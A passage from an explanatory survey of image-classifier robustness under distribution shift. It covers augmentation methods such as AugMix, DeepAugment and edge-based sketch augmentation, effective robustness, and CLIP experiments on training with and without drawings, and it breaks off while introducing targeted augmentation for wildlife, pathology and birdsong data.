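3. Overlay the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
4. Blend the overlay with the original, x_new = m × x_original + (1 − m) × x_overlay, where m is a random number between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat the whole procedure to get a second altered version.

Long chains of image operations can make a photograph unrecognisable. Overlaying the results of several short chains and blending in the original gives varied images that still show the object.

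The network then trains on all three versions with the loss

L(p_original, y) + λ × JS(p_original; p_new1; p_new2)

where each p is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term penalises wrong answers on the original photograph. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average divergence of the three predictions from their mean. It is zero only if the network gives the same prediction for all three versions.

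Hendrycks and colleagues left out of AugMix every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness, and they added no noise or blur. AugMix still improved the score on all 15 corruptions. They also tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same corruptions to small images in ten classes.

| | Standard training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary ImageNet images | 23.9% | 22.4% |
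| Mean corruption error on ImageNet-C | 80.6 | 68.4 |
| Error on CIFAR-10-C (Wide ResNet) | 26.9% | 11.2% |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C came from the variety produced by random chains of operations, which alone lowered the error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Overlaying and blending lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the JS term lowered it to 11.2%. So a narrow result about two kinds of noise does not extend to augmentation in general.

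DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, passes each photograph through a network that normally compresses or sharpens images. It randomly alters that network, for example by setting some of its internal numbers to zero or reversing their sign. The output still shows the object, but with distorted colours and textures. The classifier then trains on the clean photographs and two distorted copies of the whole dataset.

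DeepAugment lowered the mean corruption error of a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 60.4. Together with AugMix, it reached 53.6. (The starting score differs from the 80.6 above, which Hendrycks and colleagues also obtained when they used different training code.)

### Coarse patterns and fine detail

Training a network on noisy images makes it worse at handling some corruptions. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation based on frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and the high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur.

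Fine detail or coarse blobs of colour alone can be enough to classify many photographs. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures reduced to fine detail. People can hardly see anything in such pictures, but the networks labelled more than half of them correctly. With only coarse blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%.

Fine detail helps predict the label in ordinary photographs, and standard training does not discourage a network from using it. Gaussian noise obscures this detail, so a network trained on noisy images relies more on coarse patterns. This makes it more accurate on images with noise and many kinds of blur, which mainly affect fine detail, but less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast, which mainly affect coarse patterns.

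Yin and colleagues checked this by adding equally strong noise of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the network trained with Gaussian noise. With high-frequency noise, the noise-trained network did far better.

The frequency account also suggests a remedy for fog, but the remedy failed when Yin and colleagues tried it. They trained a network on "fog noise" that contained as much of each frequency as the fog corruption does. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog, and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models Out Of Line* that an image is recognisable mostly because of how its waves line up. Fog noise matches only the strength of the waves, which may be why it was a poor substitute for fog.

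Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also looked for a property of a network that would predict its robustness. They compared the network's accuracy on ordinary images, several measures of how smoothly its output changes, and its sensitivity to different frequencies. No measure consistently explained robustness best, and often none explained it well.

### Similarity between augmentation and corruption

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compared alterations by their overall visual effect. They fed images through a trained network before and after an alteration t, and recorded the average change in its last internal layer, f(t). Alterations with similar visual effects have similar values of f. The distance between an augmentation A and a corruption C is then

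distance(A, C) = minimum over samples a from A of ‖f(a) − average of f(c) over C‖

Because the formula takes the minimum, an augmentation counts as close to a corruption if even one of its many random results resembles it.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the augmentation's distance from the corruption was above 0.6, so closer augmentations generally gave fewer errors. Brightness was an exception, possibly because it varies so much from image to image that f captures it poorly.

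One of their examples shows how an "unseen" corruption can be present in training. None of the nine operations blurs an image, but several shifted copies of a photograph overlaid on each other look like motion blur. Augmentations that moved or bent the image reduced errors on motion blur, while colour changes didn't help. AugMix also overlays shifted copies, and its score on motion blur improved from 84 to 66, its second-largest gain on ImageNet-C.

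Mintun and colleagues then chose new corruptions that were very different from those in ImageNet-C. Augmentations designed for robustness did significantly worse on these than on ImageNet-C, though some still beat standard training. So they had succeeded on ImageNet-C partly because they resembled its corruptions and partly because they made models more robust in general.

Augmentation can make a model robust to a corruption even when few training images contain it. In another test, Mintun and colleagues mixed two augmentations, motion blur and impulse noise (random bright or dark pixels), in varying proportions. Errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the training images was almost zero. By contrast, ten counterexamples among 200,000 number sequences had no effect in Jha and colleagues' experiment.

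Two differences probably explain this. Those ten sequences had to counteract an easier rule that was nearly always right, while noise doesn't predict any particular label. Augmentation also generates new noise each time it alters an image, so altering 1% of images over a hundred passes through 50,000 images produces 50,000 noisy examples.

### Filling the neighbourhood of each image

Yoo and Yoon (2025) offer a more general theory in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. Training adjusts a network's parameters until the loss, a measure of its errors, reaches a minimum. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. Earlier work had linked flat minima to better accuracy on new data.

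The theory starts from an equivalence between changing the image and changing the network:

f(x + δ; θ) = f(x; θ + Δ)

Here x is the image, θ is the parameters, and δ and Δ are small changes to x and θ. Yoo and Yoon show how large a change to one can be needed to get the same output as a small change to the other. If a network has a low loss on every slightly altered version of its training images, its loss is also low for a range of nearby parameters, which means the minimum is flat. The argument requires an augmentation that can produce every image within some distance γ of the original.

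From this, Yoo and Yoon derive an upper bound on the error after a shift from the training distribution D to a new distribution T:

error on T < error on the augmented training set + ½ Div(D, T) + complexity term

A larger γ makes the complexity term smaller, but Div(D, T), which measures how far apart the two distributions are, does not depend on the augmentation. It reaches its maximum of 2 when none of the new inputs could have occurred in the original training data. The bound includes half of this value, so it then exceeds an error rate of 100%. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a completely absent context, however densely the augmentation fills the neighbourhood of each image.

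Yoo and Yoon tested five augmentations: AugMix, DeepAugment, RandAugment, PixMix (which mixes other pictures into an image) and StyleAug (which repaints an image in a random style). They measured how many altered images stayed within a small distance of the original, and then how well the trained networks classified corrupted images. They also used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, to test classifiers on a style missing from their training set. In the table, "close" means within a distance of 0.5 for CIFAR-100 and 50 for ImageNet, whose images are larger.

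| | Close to original, CIFAR-100 | Change in error, CIFAR-100-C | Close to original, ImageNet | Change in error, ImageNet-C | Change in accuracy, PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 9.9% | −16.4 | 3.2% | −0.03 | +2.3 |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | −12.5 | 1.0% | −2.5 | +3.6 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | −23.9 | 1.7% | −7.9 | −0.3 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | +3.3 | 3.1% | −12.7 | −15.4 |
| StyleAug | 0% | +11.9 | 0.1% | +6.2 | +3.9 |

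The results for DeepAugment are the best evidence for the theory. On CIFAR-100, it produced almost no images close to the originals and made the network worse, while on ImageNet it produced many such images and helped a lot. StyleAug produced very few on either dataset and did badly on corrupted images.

Yoo and Yoon also conclude that denser augmentations give larger gains, but their results don't support this. PixMix beat AugMix on CIFAR-100-C with about an eightieth of its density. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment were almost equally dense, yet AugMix barely helped and DeepAugment helped most. StyleAug gave the largest gain on PACS without the nearby images that the theory requires. Similarity explains this result more easily, because StyleAug and the shift in PACS both change a picture's style.

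These 2025 experiments use a ResNet-50 and a Wide ResNet, designs that are about ten years old. They show what an augmentation adds to a given network, but they don't measure how robust the best current image models are.

### Effective robustness

A corruption benchmark only approximates the changes that a classifier faces in use. To test those changes, researchers collect new photographs and leave them unaltered. But a classifier that improves on ordinary test images usually improves on the new photographs too, so an augmentation can appear to protect against a shift when it has only made the classifier better in general.

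Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two effects with a measure they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy as f. Taori and colleagues obtained β by rescaling each accuracy p to log(p ÷ (1 − p)) and fitting a line to the accuracies of 78 standard models.

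Suppose standard models that score 76% on ordinary images typically score 64% on the new photographs, and those that score 80% typically score 69%. If an augmentation raises a model from 76% to 80% on ordinary images and from 64% to 69% on the new photographs, the model gains five points under the shift, but its effective robustness is 69 − 69 = 0. If the model had stayed at 76% on ordinary images and reached 67% on the new photographs, its effective robustness would be 67 − 64 = 3 points.

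High effective robustness does not by itself make a model useful. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on images with tiny changes computed to mislead it, gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. But the adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same networks without adversarial training. They lost even more accuracy on the easier frames, which lowered the accuracy expected of them on the harder ones.

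### From artificial to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, both artificial and natural. One natural test was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Another was ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes. Others used video frames, or photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had mislabelled them.

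Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness to natural shifts. For effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24. One network trained on images with exaggerated colours lost only 1 point of accuracy on such images, compared with 12 for a standard network. On difficult video frames, however, it lost 18 points and the standard network lost 19.

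The main exception to this pattern was training on larger and more varied data. Among the more accurate models, these had the following effective robustness on ImageNetV2:

| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet photographs from 11,000 classes | 2.1 points |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 points |
| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | 300 million images collected by Google | 1.1 points |
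| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 points |

These gains are small, and standard models vary by almost as much. GoogLeNet was 1.0 points above the fitted line, and a wide version of ResNet-101 was 0.9 points below it. The last two rows also show that a very large dataset does not guarantee an improvement.

Taori and colleagues then tested whether quantity alone had any effect by training networks on as little as one thirty-second of the ImageNet photographs in each class, and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. This agrees with what Friedman and Chowers found about dataset size. The result doesn't prove that diversity produced the gains from the larger datasets, which also differed in size, labels and training method.

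### Drawings, blur and French shopfronts

Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about augmentation in 2020, after collecting several natural test sets. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Such images are largely absent from ImageNet's training set because its annotators were told to accept only photographs. A second test set contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. To test the effect of a change in geography, the team trained networks on 200,000 pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and tested them on shopfronts in France.

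The table gives the error rates of a ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report the combination of both augmentations for shopfronts.

| Test images | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, the same 200 classes | 7.9% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Drawings and other renditions | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 53.2% |
| Blurry photographs | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.7% |
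| Shopfronts in North America | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% | – |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% | – |

With both augmentations, the error on renditions fell by almost 11 points while the error on ordinary photographs hardly changed, so general improvement can't explain the drop. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs lowered the error on renditions by only 1 point. But the network trained with both augmentations still mislabelled more than half of the renditions, so they were far from closing the gap with ordinary photographs.

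AugMix gave a gain of 1.3 points on French shopfronts and about half that on North American ones. DeepAugment worsened results on both. Hendrycks and colleagues note that French shops differ visibly in architecture and design. Distorting the colours and textures of North American shopfronts does not reproduce those differences.

They found that augmentation also gave little extra robustness on photographs of clothing when they varied the viewpoint, zoom, garment size and how much of the garment was hidden. It raised scores under these shifts by about as much as one would expect from the higher scores on ordinary images.

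Hendrycks and colleagues presented these results as evidence against the claim that augmentation doesn't help with natural shifts. But their measurements are compatible with those of Taori and colleagues, who added ImageNet-R and DeepAugment to their own comparison and confirmed the gain. With DeepAugment and AugMix together, effective robustness on renditions was 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network. DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

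The disagreement comes from treating "natural" shifts as a single category. Drawings differ from photographs in texture and fine detail, which DeepAugment and AugMix change at random. ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the French shopfronts mostly differ from the training images in content and composition, and neither augmentation changes those. Similarity between the augmentation and the shift, which Mintun and colleagues found to matter for artificial corruptions, thus seems to matter for natural shifts too, although they did not measure it there.

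Augmentation and extra data also helped with different things. Both teams tested versions of ResNeXt-101 that differed only in how they were trained. The first three columns below come from Taori and colleagues, and the last from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Training of ResNeXt-101 | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Error on renditions |
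|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.3% | 49.7% | −0.3 points | 57.5% |
| ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix | 79.9% | 65.6% | 0.3 points | 47.9% |
| Instagram images, then ImageNet | 82.7% | 60.8% | 1.6 points | 24.2% |

Augmenting about a million photographs helped more on corruptions than adding a billion new pictures. The new pictures helped more on the other tests, by a very large margin on renditions. But they came from Instagram, where people post drawings, toys and tattoos, so renditions may not have been new to the network trained on them. Neither team knew how many of the billion images were renditions, and Taori and colleagues had asked the network's developers for more information.

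## CLIP models trained with and without drawings

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI introduced in 2021, trained on 400 million captioned images. It was much more accurate than ImageNet classifiers on sketches and paintings. A training set that large may well contain millions of drawings, as the Instagram images may have, but many researchers concluded that CLIP could recognise objects in styles that were not in its training data. To find out how much the drawings mattered, researchers trained new CLIP models without them.

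### How CLIP works

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. In each training step, the networks process a batch of images and their captions. The loss, called a contrastive loss, falls when an image's embedding moves closer to its own caption's embedding and away from those of the other captions.

CLIP can then classify images without any further training. A user writes captions such as "a photo of a saxophone" for every class, and the prediction is

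the class c for which f(x) · w_c is largest

Here f(x) is the embedding of the image, w_c is the average embedding of the captions that name class c, and the dot product measures how similar the two embeddings are.

Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy when tested on ImageNetV2 instead of the ordinary test photographs, while the CLIP models lost about 6. No earlier training method had given a large gain on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so CLIP's effective robustness was unusually high even on tests that contain no drawings.

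### Five possible causes

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so its robustness could have had several causes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five, relying on earlier work for one of them, the number of training images.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
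| Number of images | Train on random subsets of the same data | Accuracy changed, but effective robustness did not |
| Captions in training | Train on the same photographs with captions or with class labels | Similar effective robustness |
| Wording of the captions used to classify | Try more than a hundred variants | Effective robustness rose only when accuracy fell |
| Contrastive loss | Train on ImageNet with contrastive methods that use no text | Little or no effective robustness |
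| Choice of images | Train on a different set of photographs, almost without text | Effective robustness close to CLIP's |

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with class labels. The model trained with text was less accurate on ImageNet (31.5% against 48.7%), but both models were about as robust as expected for their accuracy, and far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

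Fang and colleagues tested the role of the images using YFCC-15M, a set of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP training on this set gives high effective robustness. They first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%.

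Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more diverse, and that captions help mainly by making such a diverse set easy to collect. Their experiments are good evidence that the choice of images matters. But they did not vary diversity itself, so we can't tell from their results whether a wide range of photographs teaches a model to recognise objects in any style, or whether the training set simply contains the styles used in the tests.

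### Sorting 200 million web images

In an earlier study, researchers removed the images in a web collection that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP models trained on the rest still did well. This seemed to rule out the second explanation. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings and similar pictures, so a model that had not seen a particular sketch of a lion may still have seen thousands of other sketches.

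They therefore removed the whole style from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, using a version with about 200 million images and few near-duplicates. They sorted it as follows:

1. One researcher labelled 19,000 images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Pictures with fine texture, such as photographs and realistic computer graphics, counted as natural. Pictures with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and most paintings, counted as renditions.
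2. The team trained several classifiers on 13,000 of these images and chose the best one for each style.
3. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of the images picked out in a validation set had the right label. At this setting, the classifiers missed more than half of the images of each kind.
4. They ran both classifiers on the whole collection, which gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and set aside the other 64%.

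According to the same classifiers, at least 7.9% of the web collection (about 16 million images) consisted of renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet (about 5,000 images). Sketches and paintings are therefore rare in the training data of an ImageNet classifier but common in that of a CLIP model trained on web images.

Many of the test sets were mixed as well. One source of test images was DomainNet, which contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. In a sample of 1,000 of its "paintings", about 10% were natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cleaned the test sets with the same classifiers, because a model can get some answers right on a mixed test without recognising any paintings.

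### Accuracy with and without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. The first set contained only natural images. In two others, they replaced 13 or 16 million of those images with renditions. The fourth was a random sample of the web collection. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of natural images and seven of renditions.

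| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million renditions, the rest natural | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million renditions, the rest natural | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. Since all the training sets were the same size, the gain must come from what the images show.

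On ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and a set of difficult photographs, the CLIP model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full web mixture. On renditions, its effective robustness was much closer to that of ImageNet classifiers. Training on a wide range of web photographs thus seems to improve robustness to unusual photographs much more than robustness to drawings.

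The sorting did not control which objects appeared in each style, so the natural set may have contained fewer pictures of some tested objects. This is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because the natural and rendition tests cover largely the same classes and accuracy on the natural tests did not fall. Some renditions may also have remained in the natural set, in which case removing them would probably have lowered accuracy on renditions further.

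These models are small by current standards, and their training sets are much smaller than the original CLIP's. To test whether training-set size mattered, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained pairs of models on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images. One model in each pair trained on natural images and the other on a random sample of the web collection. On most rendition tests, the model trained on natural images was only about 0.4 times as accurate as the other, and this ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew.

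*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports a consistent result on 33 test datasets, where fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet lowered its accuracy on the datasets that differed most from ImageNet. This is weaker evidence about coverage because fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it acquired earlier.

### Why photographs make each drawing more useful

Photographs still helped indirectly with renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues took natural-image training sets of different sizes and added increasing numbers of renditions to each. Models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

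Natural images may teach a model some features that are also useful for recognizing renditions. For example, a model can learn from photographs that a saxophone has a curved body and a flared bell. A few drawings may then be enough to teach it how such shapes look as lines on paper. Without the photographs, it would have to learn both from the drawings. A small number of drawings would therefore help more when the rest of the dataset is large, although photographs alone did not make up for the absence of drawings.

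The best proportion of renditions is unclear. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recommend between one and three natural images per rendition in their text, but between one and three renditions per natural image in a figure caption. Their results do show that a mixture gives better overall accuracy than either style alone.

### Sketches and the styles around them

An experiment that leaves out every kind of rendition at once can't show whether training on one style can replace training on another. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) left out one style at a time. They trained small CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs and added images from DomainNet, whose drawn styles are clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick line drawings.

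The test covered 15 classes, including lion, pizza, saxophone and traffic light. For each test image, the model chose among all 345 DomainNet classes. For each tested style, the training sets were similar in size. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs.

| Tested style | Photographs only | Photographs and the four other styles | All styles, including the tested classes in the tested style |
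|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 20.3% | 27.4% | 36.6% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 13.6% | 18.8% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Quick line drawings | 0.8% | 4.8% | 51.5% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 30.1% | 44.3% |

Adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, with no DomainNet sketches in training. This was a little over 40% of the gain from adding both the other styles and sketches of the tested classes. Most of the improvement came from clipart and paintings, while infographics and quick drawings added little or slightly lowered accuracy. Adding other styles did not change accuracy on paintings.

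This is evidence that a model can recognise a style missing from its training data. But how similar the training styles are to the test style again seems to matter more than how many there are. Training on clipart helped most with sketches, and vice versa.

Other styles could also stand in for missing sketches, but adding them did not help when the training set already contained sketches of all 345 classes. In that case, accuracy was 50.3% with photographs as the only other style and 44.3% with every style included. Kempf and colleagues kept the total number of images about the same, so adding other styles meant including fewer sketches.

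Adding other styles helped less when larger web collections replaced the ImageNet photographs in the training data. The gain was 3.6 points with CC3M, which contains about 3 million captioned images, and 2.9 points with CC12M, which contains about 12 million. Both collections already include drawings, and the model based on CC12M recognised 48.3% of sketches before Kempf and colleagues added any other styles.

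Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on class labels, with similar results. Their accuracy on sketches rose from 15.0% to 27.4% when they also trained on other styles. CLIP was slightly better in both cases, which suggests that captions may make a small difference. But on clipart, the classifier trained with the other styles reached 30.8%, against CLIP's 27.4%.

### When more sketches did not help

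Kempf and colleagues found that a model did no better on sketches of objects such as saxophones when it had already seen sketches of other objects, although they had expected it to. They added sketches of the 330 DomainNet classes outside the test to training data that included photographs and other styles. Accuracy on the 15 tested classes was 28.1%, compared with 30.1% without any sketches, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs.

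The researchers suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. In this training set, every sketch belongs to one of the 330 classes, so a model can learn that a sketch never shows a saxophone or a lion. At test time, it may then label a sketch of a lion as another animal that it has seen in sketches. The added examples have made sketch style a spurious feature.

To check this, they replaced the sketches with sketches of objects outside the 345 DomainNet classes. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but the classes it had seen as sketches were no longer among the possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, even though the training set had no sketches of the tested classes. An ordinary classifier also improved, from 22.2% to 30.1%.

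In a further experiment, sketches of the 330 classes were gradually removed, while sketches of other objects were kept. Accuracy rose as more were removed, with two exceptions. This supports the shortcut explanation, because a general lack of sketches would have lowered accuracy.

When engineers fill a coverage gap by collecting images in a missing style for some classes, accuracy on the other classes can stay the same or even fall if the style then predicts the class. A count of sketches would show better coverage without a matching gain in accuracy.

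It may also explain why removing near-duplicates of test images had so little effect in the earlier study. Millions of other drawings remained in the collection, many presumably of objects outside the test classes. Kempf and colleagues think such drawings could have kept accuracy high, although they have not ruled out other causes.

Without sketches of the tested classes, the best accuracy was 7 points below the 44.3% reached with them. As Kempf and colleagues added these sketches in steps, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line and reached its maximum only with all of them. In some of the experiments with language models, by contrast, a few examples brought most of the benefit.

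### Quick line drawings

DomainNet's quick drawings are rough doodles made of a few lines. A model trained on photographs and the other four styles recognised only 4.8% of them. Adding quick drawings of the other 330 classes to the training set lowered this to 1.7%, although the model recognised 50.7% of quick drawings from those 330 classes. It had therefore learned to recognise doodles, but could not use its training on lions in other styles to recognise a doodle of a lion.

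Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions. About half named the style, as in "a doodle of a lion", which might have led the model to separate doodles from other images. The doodle embeddings did form a separate cluster. With neutral captions such as "an image of a lion", the cluster moved closer to the other styles, but accuracy on unseen classes fell to 0.7%.

They then looked at the earlier layers of the image network. For each class in each style, they estimated which neurons had the most influence on the prediction and which earlier neurons had the most influence on those. This gives a diagram of connected neurons, called a circuit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits for quick drawings had an average similarity of 0.218 to the circuits for the same classes in other styles, compared with an average of 0.268 for the remaining styles.

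This fits the idea that the network processes doodles along a partly separate route. Such a route can work for the classes it was trained on, but it can't use what the network has learned about other classes from photographs and sketches. In another test, models trained on more styles had more features in common across styles in their final embeddings and generalised better to clipart and sketches.

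The evidence is only correlational, and the difference between 0.218 and 0.268 is modest. Paintings had a similarity of 0.266, close to the 0.273 for sketches, yet other styles improved accuracy on sketches but not on paintings. A model may need shared features to apply what it learned from one style to another, but they don't predict how much another style will help.

### Coverage and quantity in generated images

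Photographs and drawings differ in many ways, and no one can list everything that a web collection covers. Friedman and Chowers avoided this problem by generating their images. They found that widening the range of the training set made classifiers robust, but doubling its size did not.

Unlike the CLIP experiments, these experiments involve no change of style. A person would hardly notice the difference between the training and test pictures, but the classifiers still lost accuracy. Gaps in training-set coverage can therefore lower accuracy even when people can't see them.

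Friedman and Chowers also measured how far the shifted pictures lay from the training set:

distance = average, over all shifted pictures, of the distance to the nearest training picture

The loss of accuracy grew roughly in proportion to this distance, both with and without RandAugment, although more slowly with it.

### Turning photographs into drawings

The CLIP experiments show that unaltered photographs are a poor replacement for drawings. Neither Mayilvahanan and colleagues nor Kempf and colleagues tried making photographs look like drawings, so the experiments don't show whether such altered photographs would also be a poor replacement. Other researchers have tried this with classifiers.

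Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, scrambled the texture of photographs and kept the larger shapes. Their method replaces each pixel with a random weighted sum of the pixels in a small square around it:

new image = original image ∗ Θ, with every weight in Θ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 ÷ (3k²)

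Here ∗ means that the same weights apply at every position, k is the width of the square in pixels, and 3 is the number of colour channels. With k = 1, the method changes only the colours, while with k = 7 it also distorts details smaller than about seven pixels. The weights and the width change at random, so the network can't rely on any particular texture.

An AlexNet trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs recognised 10.3% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. Accuracy rose to 18.1% when the training photographs were altered with random convolutions, and to 17.6% when they were repainted in other styles. Neither method used sketches in training, and both networks still misclassified more than four out of five test images.

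Xu and colleagues trained networks on three of the four styles in PACS and tested them on the fourth. Random convolutions, combined with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, raised accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 72.0%. Accuracy on photographs fell from 86.8% to 81.8%, probably because texture is a useful clue in photographs. In the CLIP experiments, training on renditions lowered accuracy on natural images much less.

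Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2022), in *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches*, imitated sketches more closely. They turned each photograph into a line drawing in the following steps:

1. Find the edges in the photograph with one of three edge detectors, chosen at random.
2. Rotate the result by up to five degrees, crop it and sometimes flip it.
3. Reduce every edge to a thin line.
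4. Keep only the stronger lines, using a randomly chosen rule for what counts as strong.
5. Delete fragments of fewer than ten pixels.

The random choices turn the same photograph into drawings with different amounts of detail. The network trained first on ImageNet photographs, then only on these drawings.

The results on carefully drawn sketches are the strongest evidence that augmentation can replace a missing style. On PACS, which has seven classes, accuracy on sketches rose from 32.6% to 70.6%, while the best general-purpose method in the comparison reached 58.5%. On Sketchy, which has 125 classes, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 49.7%, and to 57.2% after pretraining on line drawings made from almost a million other photographs.

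The extra information came mostly from the designers, who knew that people tend to draw the outlines of things. The three edge detectors had learned from 200 photographs with hand-traced outlines, but these tracings were not essential. Accuracy on Sketchy was 44.9% with the Canny detector, which follows a fixed formula, and 47.0% in a comparable version with one of the trained detectors.

The method barely helped with quick line drawings. In a larger test with 874 possible classes, Efthymiadis and colleagues raised accuracy from 3.9% to 26.0% on Sketchy, but only from 3.9% to 5.2% on DomainNet's quick drawings. Quick drawings leave out most of an object's outline and exaggerate the rest, so tracing the edges of a photograph doesn't reproduce them. In *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026), generated training images also helped much more with clipart, paintings and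 sketches than with quick drawings.

None of these augmentation experiments used CLIP, so they cannot show how far augmentation could close the gap between 17.8% and 40.8% on renditions. Efthymiadis and colleagues tested their network only on sketches, so it is also unknown whether one model could learn from traced outlines and remain accurate on photographs. An experiment that applied both methods to the 57 million natural images, without adding any renditions, would answer both questions.

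## Wildlife cameras, tissue slides and bird recordings

Tracing the edges of photographs worked well for careful sketches because the designers knew how people draw. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of knowledge in three practical tasks from biology and medicine, where a model has to work in places that supplied no training data. Their targeted augmentations vary only the features that differ between places and don't help predict the answer. Their results are the strongest evidence that augmentation can protect a model against a real shift.

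### The three tasks

In the camera task, the model classifies the animal in a photograph from a fixed wildlife camera into one of 182 classes. The training set, from the iWildCam collection, has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, and the test photographs come from other cameras. Each camera always points at the same scene, so its photographs have nearly identical backgrounds.

In the slide task, which uses Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a small patch of a tissue slide contains a tumour. The training slides come from three hospitals, and the test slides come from elsewhere.

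For the bird task, Gao and colleagues built a dataset called BirdCalls from published recordings made in the northeastern United States, Hawaii and the southwestern Amazon basin. The model classifies a five-second clip as one of 31 species or as containing no bird. It trains on 2,089 clips from nine microphones and is tested on 724 clips from three others.

Here, each camera, hospital or microphone is a domain. As in the earlier wildlife example, features that depend on the domain are either useful for predicting the answer or spurious.

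| | Cameras | Slides | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The animal | The cells | The call |
| Useful domain features | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Features related to the stage of the cancer | Habitat sounds, such as local insects |
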